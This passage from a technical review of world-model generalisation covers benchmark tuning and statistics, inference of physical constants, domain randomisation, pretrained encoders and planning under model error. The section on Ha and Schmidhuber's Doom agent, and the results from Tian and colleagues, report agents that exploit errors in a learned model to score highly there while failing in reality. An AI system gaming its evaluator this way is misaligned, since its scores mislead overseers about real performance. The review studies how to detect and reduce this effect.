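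The other route is tuning, or choosing settings by their scores on the test mazes. Suppose a planner's true success rate is 50% under each of 20 settings, and each setting is tried once in each of 20 mazes. The standard error of each score is 11 points. If the scores vary independently, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 71%.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* tries 56 combinations of settings for the flat planner and 147 for the hierarchical one at each level of difficulty. It also tunes the model-free methods separately for each level, and describes no separate validation mazes. The extra combinations might add a few points to the hierarchical planner's score, but probably not 39. Sobal and colleagues likewise chose different settings for different numbers of training layouts. As with DUTD, the remedy is to choose settings without using the final test layouts.

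Outside pressure to do this is weak. Science and Technology Daily reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reviewed 102 public benchmarks for world models, robotics and related fields and found that some benchmark builders were also competing on their own benchmarks.

### Layouts, not episodes, set the precision

A test with 500 episodes sounds precise, but if they come from only ten mazes, it is not. Some mazes are easier than others, so episodes in the same maze tend to succeed or fail together. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes in the same layout. With $k$ layouts and $m$ episodes in each, the variance of the average success rate is

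$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{\rho}{k}+\frac{1-\rho}{km}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single outcome. Independent episodes would give $\sigma^2/n$, so the effective number of episodes is one divided by the bracket. For ten layouts, 50 episodes each and $\rho=0.5$, this is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{0.5/10+0.5/500}=\frac{1}{0.051}\approx20 .$$

At a success rate of 70%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, compared with 2 points for 500 independent episodes. Running ten times as many episodes in the same mazes would barely reduce it, because most of the error depends only on the number of layouts. Spreading the same 500 episodes over more mazes would reduce it substantially.

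| Layouts | Episodes in each | Equivalent independent episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 50 | 10 | 91 |
| 100 | 5 | 167 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 |

The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. Researchers can estimate $\rho$ from their own results if they run at least two episodes in some of the layouts.

Sobal and colleagues' main test uses 40 layouts with one trial each. This is an efficient use of 40 trials, but a success rate near 50% still has a standard error of 8 points. Their test by edit distance uses five layouts with five trials each at every distance. With $\rho=0.5$, those 25 trials give about as much information as eight independent ones, and the standard error rises to 17 points. The error bands in their plots omit this uncertainty because they show the variation among three training runs tested on the same layouts. Comparisons between methods are more reliable than the individual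 rates because every method is tested on the same mazes, so a hard maze lowers all their scores.

The training layouts are a sample too. Sobal and colleagues generated one dataset for each number of layouts. PLDM succeeded after training on five mazes, but a different five might have given a better or worse model. Only repeating the experiment with new training layouts would show how much the choice of mazes matters.

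## Unseen physics and unseen appearance

An agent can see the walls of a new maze, or find them by walking around, but a block that has become heavier looks the same as before. A world model should predict a different movement for the same push if the block's mass changes, but the same movement if only its colour changes. Training a model to ignore differences between configurations therefore helps when colour varies but does harm when mass varies.

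A researcher can test for either response by replaying the same actions from the same starting state. In a recoloured scene, the predicted positions should match the original ones. With a heavier block, the predictions should change to match the new outcomes once the model has received observations that reveal the mass.

Appearance sometimes carries information about physics. In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (2026), a robot pushes a box towards a goal. In one test, a weight hidden in the box moves its centre of mass without any visible change. In another, a cloth under half of the track changes the friction on one side of the box. The cloth is visible, so a model that ignored every change in the background would miss evidence that the friction had changed.

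### What a few pushes can reveal

Suppose a block of mass $m$ rests on a floor with friction force $f$. A push of force $a$, if it exceeds $f$, gives the block a speed after one second of

$$v=\frac{a-f}{m}.$$

Half of the training blocks have a mass of 1 kg and half have a mass of 4 kg, but they all look identical. Without friction, a push of 4 newtons gives the lighter blocks a speed of 4 m/s and the heavier blocks a speed of 1 m/s. A model that receives only the current image and the action minimises its squared error by predicting the average, 2.5 m/s, which is wrong by 1.5 m/s for every block. *PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in image-based world models, whose predictions can collapse to an average over the training configurations.

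One earlier push would settle the question here, but not if friction also varies. A speed of 1 m/s after a push of 4 newtons fits a 4 kg block without friction, and it also fits a 2 kg block with a friction force of 2 newtons. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) makes this point about robots, for which a heavier load and higher friction can both appear as resistance to acceleration. The two blocks respond differently to a push of 8 newtons, with speeds of 2 and 3 m/s. Two pushes of different strength are therefore enough to find the mass:

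$$m=\frac{a_1-a_2}{v_1-v_2}.$$

If the behaviour policy always pushes with the same force, the two explanations can't be told apart, however long the history is. This ambiguity only matters when a planner considers a harder push.

### Inferring the constants from recent transitions

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020), in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the inference its own network. A context encoder takes the last 5 or 10 transitions, in the form of actions and changes of state, and outputs a vector $\hat c_t$ of 10 numbers. A forward model $f$ uses this vector to predict the next state, and a backward model $b$ uses it to work out the previous one. All three networks train together on

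$$L=-\frac1M\sum_{i=t}^{t+M-1}\Bigl[\log f(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,\hat c_t)+\beta\log b(s_i\mid s_{i+1},a_i,\hat c_t)\Bigr],$$

where $M$ is 5 or 10 and $\beta$ weights the backward term. The same vector has to serve for several future steps, which favours information that stays constant, such as mass, over details of the current movement. Nobody tells the encoder what the mass is. At test time the weights stay fixed and only $\hat c_t$ changes, as in the models that learn a maze from context.

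On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Lee and colleagues multiplied the masses of all body parts by one factor and the damping of all joints by another. Training factors ranged from 0.75 to 1.25. The moderate test used 0.4, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.6, and the extreme test used 0.2, 0.3, 1.7 and 1.8. The agent planned with MPC and a known reward function. The table gives average returns over five runs.

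| Model | Training range | Moderate test | Extreme test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1,561 | 1,027 | 687 |
| Single network with past transitions as extra input | 1,301 | 761 | 662 |
| Single network with context encoder | 3,537 | 1,556 | 1,265 |
| Ensemble of networks | 4,347 | 2,020 | 1,422 |
| Ensemble with context encoder | 8,264 | 7,087 | 4,662 |

The second model received the same kind of past transitions as the context encoder but did worse than the model that received none, so the separate encoder and its training loss seem to matter.

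With the encoder, the ensemble kept 86% of its training score in the moderate test, compared with 46% without it. In the extreme test, the encoder widened the generalisation gap from 2,925 to 3,602 because it nearly doubled the training score. Much of the benefit therefore came from telling familiar robots apart, and only part of it from handling unfamiliar ones. The encoder helped less on a simulated humanoid than on HalfCheetah, raising the ensemble's extreme-test score only from 810 to 815.

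### Telling Dreamer the constants

DreamerV3 carries a recurrent state from step to step, so it could in principle infer physical constants without a separate encoder. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of training DreamerV3.

1. Train with the default constants only.
2. Train with 100 randomly chosen values and keep them hidden from the agent. This is domain randomisation, which means varying the training environment at random so that the agent has to cope with many versions of it.
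3. Do the same, but attach the true value to each observation.
4. Do the same, but feed the true value $c$ directly into the model's dynamics, $h_t=f_\theta(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1},c)$, as well as into its output layers and the policy.

With the third method, the model has to keep the constant in its latent state from the start of an imagined rollout, because there are no observations in imagination. If the model loses the value, the policy loses it too. The fourth method instead supplies the constant at every step.

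The tasks were cart-pole and Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert trained in similar conditions gets 1, which keeps an agent's score from dropping just because heavier gravity makes the task harder. The table shows scores for values outside the training range.

| Training | Cart-pole, pole length, from state measurements | Cart-pole, pole length, from images | Walker, gravity, from images | Walker, motor strength, from images |
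|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default constants only | 0.995 | 0.059 | 0.546 | 0.461 |
| Random values, hidden | 0.996 | 0.169 | 0.708 | 0.571 |
| Random values, attached to observations | 0.987 | 0.210 | 0.733 | 0.635 |
| Random values, fed into the dynamics | 1.000 | 0.374 | 0.710 | 0.623 |

For Walker's gravity, most of the improvement came from randomisation, and giving the agent the true value added little. Providing the true values can even hurt performance. When gravity and motor strength both varied and the Walker agents received state measurements, the agent with hidden constants scored 0.764 outside the training ranges, while the one with the constants in its dynamics scored 0.677. A network trained on gravity between 4.9 and 14.7 may not handle an input of 19.6 correctly.

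Comparing the two columns for pole length helps separate the effects of physics and appearance, because a longer pole both moves and looks different. With state measurements, even the agent trained on one length balanced poles from 0.1 to 1.0 units long almost perfectly, so it handled the change in physics easily. With images, the same training led to near-total failure, probably because of the change in appearance. When Prasanna and colleagues showed the third model a pole longer than any in training, it reconstructed the longest pole it had trained on.

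An agent outside a simulator rarely knows the true physical constants. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) add an encoder like Lee and colleagues' to DreamerV3 and train it to help predict the next observation from a short window of transitions. They argue that DreamerV3's recurrent state is a bottleneck because it has to store the robot's movement, noise and physical constants in the same limited space, and may need most of an episode to identify the constants. Their proof that a short window is enough assumes that the agent explores in a way that makes different constants produce distinguishable trajectories, which would not hold if the agent made only equal pushes.

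Röder and colleagues report gains of up to 96.4% over agents without context information. Their agent also often outperformed agents given the true constants when the test values lay outside the training range. This may be because an encoder responds to how the robot actually moved, and that movement can look fairly familiar even when the constants are new.

PhysiCalWorld applies the idea to LeWorldModel and DINO-WM. Before planning, the agent takes a series of exploratory actions, and an encoder compresses the recording into a single vector that the predictor uses in every later rollout. For training, Luo and colleagues only need to know which episodes share the same physics. They predict a transition from one episode using a clip from another in the same group, so the vector has to encode something the two episodes share. The method improved prediction and planning in four simulated environments,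 including when physical parameters were outside the training range.

The method has limitations. The exploratory actions must touch and move objects, because a robot cannot learn a block's mass by moving its arm through empty space. If the physics changes during the task, the stored vector is out of date until the agent explores again. Grouping could also create a shortcut. If every group in the training data had its own table colour, the encoder could recognise the group by colour and never learn to infer the physics from motion. A test that paired familiar colours with unfamiliar physics would expose this.

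### How far outside the training range the tests go

In *MrCoM*, Xiong, Mu and colleagues (2025) train one world model on three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, with varying body shapes and target speeds. The model's latent state has a random part, a deterministic part and a part that depends on a window of recent observations and actions. One added loss discourages the model from storing details that actions do not affect, and another focuses its accuracy on what matters for estimating returns. Removing the window hurt performance the most in their tests.

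Its test ranges are much narrower than those of the earlier work.

| Work | Quantity | Training range | Test values outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | HalfCheetah mass, relative to default | 0.75–1.25 | 0.2–0.5 and 1.5–1.8 |
| Prasanna and colleagues | Gravity, in m/s² | 4.9–14.7 | 0.98–3.92 and 15.68–19.6 |
| Prasanna and colleagues | Pole length | 0.35–0.75 | 0.1–0.3 and 0.8–1.0 |
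| Prasanna and colleagues | Walker motor strength | 0.5–1.5 | 0.1–0.4 and 1.6–2.0 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Torso length and size | Within 5% of default | Up to 10% from default |
| Xiong and colleagues | Torso length and size | Within 10% of default | Up to 20% from default |

Xiong and colleagues also draw test values from the whole wider interval, including the training range at its centre. If length and size vary independently, a quarter of the test robots have both values inside the training range.

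On the wider test ranges, MrCoM had the highest average score in five of six comparisons when body shapes and target speeds were both new, but in only two of six when only body shapes were new. DreamerV3 was best in two of the other four, and Lee and colleagues' method and MAMBA, another Dreamer-based agent, were best in one each. Xiong and colleagues state that MrCoM was best in five of six cases when only the physics changed, but this matches their results for test ranges equal to the training ranges, not the wider ones. The standard deviations over five seeds are mostly between 7 and 17 points on scores of around 50, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

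MrCoM collects new data from the target robot and uses it to train the policy and to continue training the world model, so the evaluation is also not a pure held-out test. The scores measure how well the model adapts, and an agent that had to control the new robot immediately might do worse.

### Four levels of randomness for a quadrotor

Domain randomisation raises the question of how much variation is enough. Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026), in *Flying on Imagination*, trained DreamerV3-based models to fly a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, to a target in a simulated room with five box-shaped obstacles. They varied the obstacle layout in four ways:

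- one fixed layout
- five fixed layouts, with one chosen at random for each episode
- new positions each time from a Sobol sequence, a method that spreads points evenly over a space
- new positions each time from independent random draws, which can leave clusters and gaps

They then tested every policy on all four types of layout and on rooms with ten obstacles. Each figure is the percentage of 200 flights that succeeded.

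| Trained on | One layout | Five layouts | Evenly spread | Independent | Ten obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layout | 99.5 | 89.5 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 54.5 |
| Five layouts | 88.0 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 55.5 |
| Evenly spread | 97.0 | 96.5 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.0 |
| Independent | 91.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 |

The policy trained on one layout was nearly perfect on that layout but crashed in 44.5% of the rooms with ten obstacles. Continuous variation clearly helped in those rooms, but more randomness did not always help. Training on five layouts was no better than training on one in the ten-obstacle rooms, and independent draws did slightly worse than evenly spread ones.

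Zanatta and colleagues suggest that the most random training made it harder for the policy to settle on a good strategy. Chance could also explain the result, because the 5-point difference between the last two policies in the ten-obstacle rooms has a standard error of about 4.6 points, even before counting variation between training runs. Independent draws also seem to cover a similar range of positions to the Sobol sequence, but less evenly, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of even coverage.

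Before policy training, the model trained on independent draws had the lowest image error when predicting ahead in such layouts, at 1.47, against 2.50 for the model trained on evenly spread draws. But the policy from the second model had the higher success rate in four of the five tests.

All four policies then flew a real quadrotor without further training. In a corridor with five panels, similar to the simulation, each policy succeeded in all three attempts. In an L-shaped corridor with industrial objects, the policy trained on one layout failed all three attempts, while the other policies succeeded in all of theirs. This agrees with the simulation, but three attempts is a small sample. A policy with a true success rate of 37% would succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time.

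These tests concern layout more than physics. Zanatta and colleagues randomised the settings of the simulated flight controller, but for all four policies, so the results do not isolate the effect of randomising them. Appearance also played little part, because the quadrotor used a depth camera, which records distances but not colours.

The choice of input can remove a shift before it reaches the model. *Before We Adapt* (2026) trained models in one of four rooms and measured their one-step prediction error in the others. The error grew when the input was the agent's position and direction, but was much more stable with distance-based inputs.

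### Do pre-trained vision networks help?

Many tasks need a colour camera. One remedy for unfamiliar scenery is to replace the agent's image encoder with one pretrained on millions of varied pictures, such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, or DINOv2. Two papers seem to disagree about whether this helps agents with world models.

Schneider, Krug and colleagues reported no gain from pre-trained encoders in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2024). They tested a range of frozen pre-trained networks in DreamerV3 and a smaller selection in TD-MPC2, an agent that combines a learned policy with MPC. On ten simulated tasks, encoders trained from scratch usually did better on unseen colours, sizes and objects.

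Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found large gains from using pre-trained visual encoders with DreamerV3. In a task where a robot arm picks up objects from a table, the table was changed from light to dark wood. The agent with an encoder trained from scratch then did worse than a random policy and tended to turn its camera away from the table. An agent with a partly fine-tuned DINOv2 lost 28% of its return. In a driving task, fog, rain and darkness cut the from-scratch agent's return by 79% in the weak test and 87% in the strong one. With a frozen DINOv2, the losses were 6% and 33%.

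| | Schneider and colleagues | Jones and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 |
| Pre-trained networks | Many, generally the largest versions | DINOv2 and CLIP, smallest available versions |
| Fine-tuning | None | None, last quarter of the layers, or all layers |
| Main visual shift | New values of features that varied in training | A new table texture or new weather, constant in training |
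| Best encoder after the shift | Usually the one trained from scratch | Frozen or partly fine-tuned |

The type of shift explains most of the disagreement. Schneider and colleagues trained on 80% of the possible colours and other variations and tested on the remaining 20%. Relying on one particular colour would have caused errors in training, so training pushed the encoder to become insensitive to colour. In Jones and colleagues' task the table never changed, so the encoder could rely on the table's texture without making errors in training, just as a model trained in one grid could treat the centre as blocked whatever the layout.

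Jones and colleagues also ran a milder test in the same table-top task, with unseen objects and positions but the table used in training. In this test, the pre-trained networks did worse than the encoder trained from scratch, as in the earlier benchmark. Both tests used the same agents, so the change of table must have caused the reversal.

Fine-tuning cannot be the main explanation, since frozen networks also handled the new table. Full fine-tuning made networks fail on the new table and in the worst weather, and lose much of their ability to classify ordinary photographs. Across the models, classification accuracy correlated strongly with performance under the hardest shifts (0.86 for the table and 0.92 for driving), though these correlations come from only a handful of models.

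The reason pre-trained networks do worse under mild shifts is less clear. Schneider and colleagues suspect that the networks' features contain too little information about reward. In one task, agents with larger errors in predicted reward tended to have lower returns (a correlation of −0.66), while errors in predicted dynamics were only weakly correlated with returns (−0.22). But fine-tuning should let a network recover the missing information, and Jones and colleagues' fine-tuned networks still did worse than the encoder trained from scratch in the mild test. They suggest that this encoder has an advantage because its convolutional design makes it respond to an object in much the same way wherever the object appears.

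Jones and colleagues also used more realistic scenes, which may suit networks trained on photographs, and only three seeds per model. Both papers measure generalisation by the agent's return, so a drop in return could come from the world model or from a policy given unfamiliar latent vectors.

Neither paper trained a from-scratch agent on many table textures and then tested it on a new one. That experiment would show how much of the benefit of pre-training could be achieved with domain randomisation instead. LeWorldModel's poor results on the version of Push-T with 24 appearances suggest that varied scenery may not be enough by itself.

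## Planning with a model that is wrong in places

An overfitted world model is usually accurate in some places. It may predict well along the routes in its training data but badly a few steps to one side of them. A planner can fail even if the inaccurate regions are small, because errors accumulate over a long rollout and a search over many plans favors those whose predicted reward is too high.

### Small errors add up

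Suppose a model has a 1% chance at each step, independent of the other steps, of predicting a false event, such as an agent passing through a wall. The probability of at least one false event in $n$ steps is $1-0.99^n$, which is 5% for 5 steps, 22% for 25 and 39% for 50. A single false event can spoil a plan because the rest of the rollout continues from the wrong side of the wall.

In a learned model, errors at different steps are seldom independent. After the model predicts a false event, its next input may be a state that never occurred in training, which makes another error more likely. The environment can also dampen errors. For example, a ball that rolls into a bowl ends up at the bottom even if the model got its starting speed wrong.

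### Search selects for errors

Suppose a planner compares 300 equally good plans, and the model's scoring errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The model is right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the largest error in its favour, which the model overrates by about 2.9 standard deviations on average. With 30 plans the figure would be 2.0. Decision analysts call this overrating the optimiser's curse. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to world models and approximates the size of the effect for $L$ nearly tied plans as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln L}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. For 300 plans this gives 3.4 standard deviations, which is a little too high.

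If the plans differ in true quality, picking the highest-scoring one is still worthwhile. When true quality and scoring error are both normally distributed with the same spread, about half of the top plan's apparent lead is real.

The curse does more harm when some plans have larger errors than others. Suppose that 290 of the 300 plans stay in familiar states, where the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other ten pass through unfamiliar states, where the standard deviation is 1. All the plans are still equally good. The model overrates the best-looking familiar plan by about 0.3 and the best-looking unfamiliar plan by about 1.5, so the planner picks an unfamiliar plan about 99% of the time.

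### An agent that exploited its learned game

The best-known example is from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The agent plays a task from the video game Doom in which it has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a world model on recordings of the game, then trained a small controller entirely inside the model.

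In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, explains that such a policy usually visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. One set of controllers scored a perfect 2,100 inside the model most of the time but did worse than a random policy in the real game.

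The remedy was to make the learned game less predictable. The model outputs a probability distribution over the next latent vector, and a temperature setting controls how random the draws are. The failed controllers had trained at a temperature of 0.1, which made the game almost deterministic, so a trick that worked once kept working. At a higher temperature, a controller cannot rely on a single quirk of the model, and the final agent trained this way solved the real task. Too much randomness would make the game too hard to learn from.

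### Longer searches and worse plans

Current planners have the same problem. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran the cross-entropy method on released world models and executed the current plan after every round of the search. On Wall, a task in which the agent must go through a door between two rooms, success with DINO-WM peaked at 56% after 11 rounds. By the standard 30 rounds, success had fallen to 39%, although the predicted cost had kept falling. After 60 rounds, success was 28%.

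The table shows how many problems the planner solved after at least one round, and how many of those the final plan failed.

| World model and task | Solved after some round | Failed by the final plan | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher (a two-jointed arm) | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | 152 | 25 | 16% |
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | 178 | 15 | 8% |
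| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | 165 | 12 | 7% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | 46 | 0 | 0% |

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

Much of the Wall result comes from a fault in the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the stored positions, and the model learned both rates. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose to 82% and the share of lost problems fell to 5%. The failures on Cube are closer to a recombination shift, because almost all the planned actions were within the training range but the model mispredicted the sequences they formed.

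The model's predicted cost cannot identify the bad plans, because the planner has already minimised it. When Tian and colleagues used it to separate failing plans from successful ones, the results were hardly better than guessing. Replanning partly corrects for bad plans. With the released settings for Wall, each search stops after ten rounds, before the plans get worse, and the agent plans again. Success reached 88% by the second plan.

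All these tests used the environments the models had trained on. A model would probably make more errors in a held-out layout, giving a search more of them to find.

### Short rollouts

The simplest remedy is to stop a rollout before many errors have built up. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, took this approach in MBPO, which starts short rollouts from states in the replay buffer instead of imagining whole episodes. They justify it with bounds on how far the policy's true return can fall below its return in the model. For full-length rollouts, with discount factor $\gamma$, largest reward $r_{\max}$ and model error $\epsilon_m$ (measured by total variation), the gap is at most

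$$\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}\epsilon_m}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

if the policy has not changed since it collected the data. With $\gamma=0.99$ and an error of 0.01, this comes to 198 times the largest reward. The best possible return is only 100 times the largest reward, so the bound guarantees nothing.

For rollouts of $k$ steps that branch off from real states, the bound simplifies to

$$\eta\ge\eta_{\text{branch}}-2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\epsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right],$$

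where $\eta$ is the true return, $\eta_{\text{branch}}$ the return with branched rollouts, $\epsilon_\pi$ the change in the policy since it collected the data, and $\epsilon_{m'}$ the model's error under the new policy. Longer rollouts reduce the first term, because more of the experience comes from the new policy, but they increase the second. Going from no rollout to one step improves the bound only if $\epsilon_{m'}<\epsilon_\pi$. The model therefore has to generalise to actions that the old policy seldom took. Janner and colleagues found that models trained on more data lost accuracy more slowly as the policy changed, which makes this condition easier to meet.

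According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy's training data can contain 5 to 20 times as many model-generated transitions as real ones, but the real ones are still needed as a check on the model's errors. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) varies the length of MBPO's rollouts according to how far the model can be trusted in each region.

A short rollout leaves out consequences that come after it ends. In TwoRoom, for example, an agent may be standing against the wall with its goal just on the other side. To get there, the agent must first move away from the goal, towards the door. If the planner simulates only a few steps and scores plans by distance to the goal, it will keep the agent where it is. The planner needs a value function to estimate how good the final state of a short rollout is, and that function can overfit too.

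### Ensembles

PETS, a planning agent from 2018, uses several networks trained on different random resamples of the data. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful but not where they are scarce. Each network also predicts a variance for the next state. Janner and colleagues explain that this variance accounts for randomness in the environment, while the differences between networks reflect uncertainty due to missing data. PETS averages a plan's score over the ensemble, so an error in one network is less likely to determine which plan it chooses. MBPO uses the same kind of ensemble but draws each step's prediction from a randomly chosen network.

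If three networks made independent errors of equal size, averaging their scores would reduce the 2.9 standard deviations in the earlier example to 1.7. Networks trained on the same data share most of their errors, however. Lu and colleagues trained versions of LeWorldModel on Push-T with different random seeds and found a correlation of about 0.8 between their errors on the best plans. With that correlation, averaging three networks reduces the overrating only to

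$$2.9\times\sqrt{0.8+0.2/3}\approx2.7$$

standard deviations.

Agreement among the networks is also weak evidence that they are accurate. If the networks train on a single grid with a wall in the centre, they may all learn to treat the centre as blocked, and then agree on the wrong prediction when the wall moves. Disagreement reveals missing data only if the networks extrapolate differently. Where disagreement does reveal missing data, it can also serve as a reward for exploring, as the next section explains.

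Computation grows with the number of networks. In Lu and colleagues' implementation, one planning call on Wall took 24 seconds with one model and 74 seconds with three.

### Penalties for doubtful regions

An agent learning from a fixed dataset cannot try a doubtful plan and correct the model afterwards. MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020, therefore make it pessimistic. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward $\hat r$,

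$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. MOReL sorts pairs of state and action into known and unknown ones by how much an ensemble disagrees about them. A rollout that enters the unknown region ends at once with a large negative reward.

If the planner with 290 familiar and ten unfamiliar plans subtracts two standard deviations from every score, the best unfamiliar plan scores about $1.5-2=-0.5$ on average and the best familiar one about $0.3-0.2=0.1$. The planner therefore usually takes the familiar plan, but it would usually do so even if one of the unfamiliar plans were truly better by 1.5. This problem is worse in a held-out configuration, where every plan may pass through unfamiliar states. The penalties then either barely change the ranking or favour standing still. Choosing $\lambda$ is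 also difficult without trials in the real environment.

Tian and colleagues tried a penalty of this kind on Wall. They retrained DINO-WM's predictor four times and penalised plans on which the original and the four retrained versions disagreed. Success rose from 39% to 61%.

The paper's own method, a round-trip check, reached 76% with a single world model. DINO-WM predicts one latent state for every block of five actions. A small inverse network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the actions between them. The check penalizes the plan if this estimate differs from the sum in the plan. In the failed plans on Wall, the actions were too large for the movement that the model predicted, and the check detected the mismatch. It added at most 3.1% to planning time in the main tests. But it could reduce success on tasks where the planner already worked well, such as the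 maze task PointMaze, where success with DINO-WM fell from 100% to 92%.

### Retraining on the planner's own failures

Another remedy is to correct the model where the planner has exploited it. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, did this for RP1, a planner that is a trained network. RP1 improves a plan in eight steps and uses 9 rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for the cross-entropy method. They inspected RP1's failures on Cube and found that the world model, LeWorldModel, had predicted successful grasps when the gripper missed the cube.

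A round of retraining has four steps.

1. Run the trained planner in the environment and record 3,600 episodes.
2. Mix them in equal parts with the original expert data.
3. Fine-tune the world model on the mixture for one pass, with a loss that keeps its encoder close to the previous version.
4. Retrain the planner in the corrected model.

The table gives success rates for goals 25 steps away. A robot that does nothing succeeds in 56% of these episodes, so the adjusted scores rescale success rates to put 56% at 0 and 100% at 100.

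| World model | Success before | Success after | Adjusted before | Adjusted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4 | 88.6 |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6 | 84.8 |

PLDM's failures fell by more than half. LeWorldModel's gain of 2.3 points could be chance, since each trained planner was tested on only 150 episodes. A second round did not reliably help. Sommer and Schilling ran two rounds for each model and kept the one with the better validation score, which was the first for LeWorldModel and the second for PLDM.

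Each round requires thousands of episodes in which the agent may fail, which are easy to run in a simulator but hard to run on a real robot. The new data correct only the errors that the current planner found. After retraining, the planner may find others, and Sommer and Schilling leave open when exploitation returns.

### MuZero on unseen Procgen levels

The remedies so far were mostly tested in familiar environments. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) measured how well a planning agent performs in held-out ones. The agent was MuZero, whose model predicts only future rewards, values (expected returns) and action preferences, not images. MuZero chooses actions by tree search, extending promising action sequences one step at a time inside the model.

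Anand and colleagues trained it for 30 million frames on each of Procgen's 16 games at the hard setting, and varied the number of training levels. They also tested three versions with self-supervised losses, which use the recorded observations as extra training targets. One reconstructs the images, a contrastive version learns to pick out the true future observation from a set of others, and a self-predictive version predicts its own future latent vectors. Scores are scaled so that 0 and 1 are the benchmark's reference minimum and maximum for each game, although some agents scored outside that range.

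| Training levels | MuZero, training | MuZero, unseen | With reconstruction, unseen | Contrastive, unseen | Self-predictive, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

As the number of training levels grew, MuZero's training score barely changed, but its generalisation gap shrank from 0.66 to 0.03, a benefit that training scores alone would not have shown. Self-supervision helped little with 10 levels and much more with 100 or above, so an experiment with only a few training levels would have missed most of its value. However, the results for 10 and 100 levels come from a single seed, and those for unlimited levels come from one or two.

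To isolate the effect of planning, Anand and colleagues built a Q-learning agent, which learns action values directly, with the same network and replay strategy as MuZero. They then trained a second version to predict several steps ahead without planning. The scores are for 500 training levels.

| Agent | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Q-learning with a model | 0.60 | 0.45 |
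| Q-learning with a model and reconstruction | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| MuZero, self-predictive | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Learning a model without planning with it added 0.09 to the score on unseen levels. Planning with the model added another 0.05, but it raised the training score by more, which widened the generalisation gap. The self-predictive loss added 0.14 and narrowed the gap. Part of self-supervision's benefit came from learning the training levels better. In the game Chaser, for example, MuZero scored only 0.28 even on the training levels, while the contrastive version scored 0.89 on both training and unseen levels.

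These scores were the best on Procgen in 2021, but the averages include some complete failures. In the game Maze, MuZero scored 0.58 on training levels and −0.25 on unseen ones. Every other version also scored below zero on unseen mazes.

### New tasks in Meta-World

Anand and colleagues also tested MuZero on Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. With new goal positions in a familiar task, both MuZero and Q-learning succeeded almost every time. Success fell sharply on new tasks, which the ML-10 and ML-45 benchmarks test after training on 10 and 45 tasks.

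| Agent | ML-10, training tasks | ML-10, new tasks | ML-45, training tasks | ML-45, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 55.9% | 10.8% |
| MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 77.2% | 17.7% |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 97.8% | 25.0% | 74.9% | 18.5% |

Planning helped here, but self-supervision did not. After 10 million more training steps on the new ML-45 tasks, MuZero reached 76.7% and Q-learning 78.1%, so MuZero had lost its advantage.

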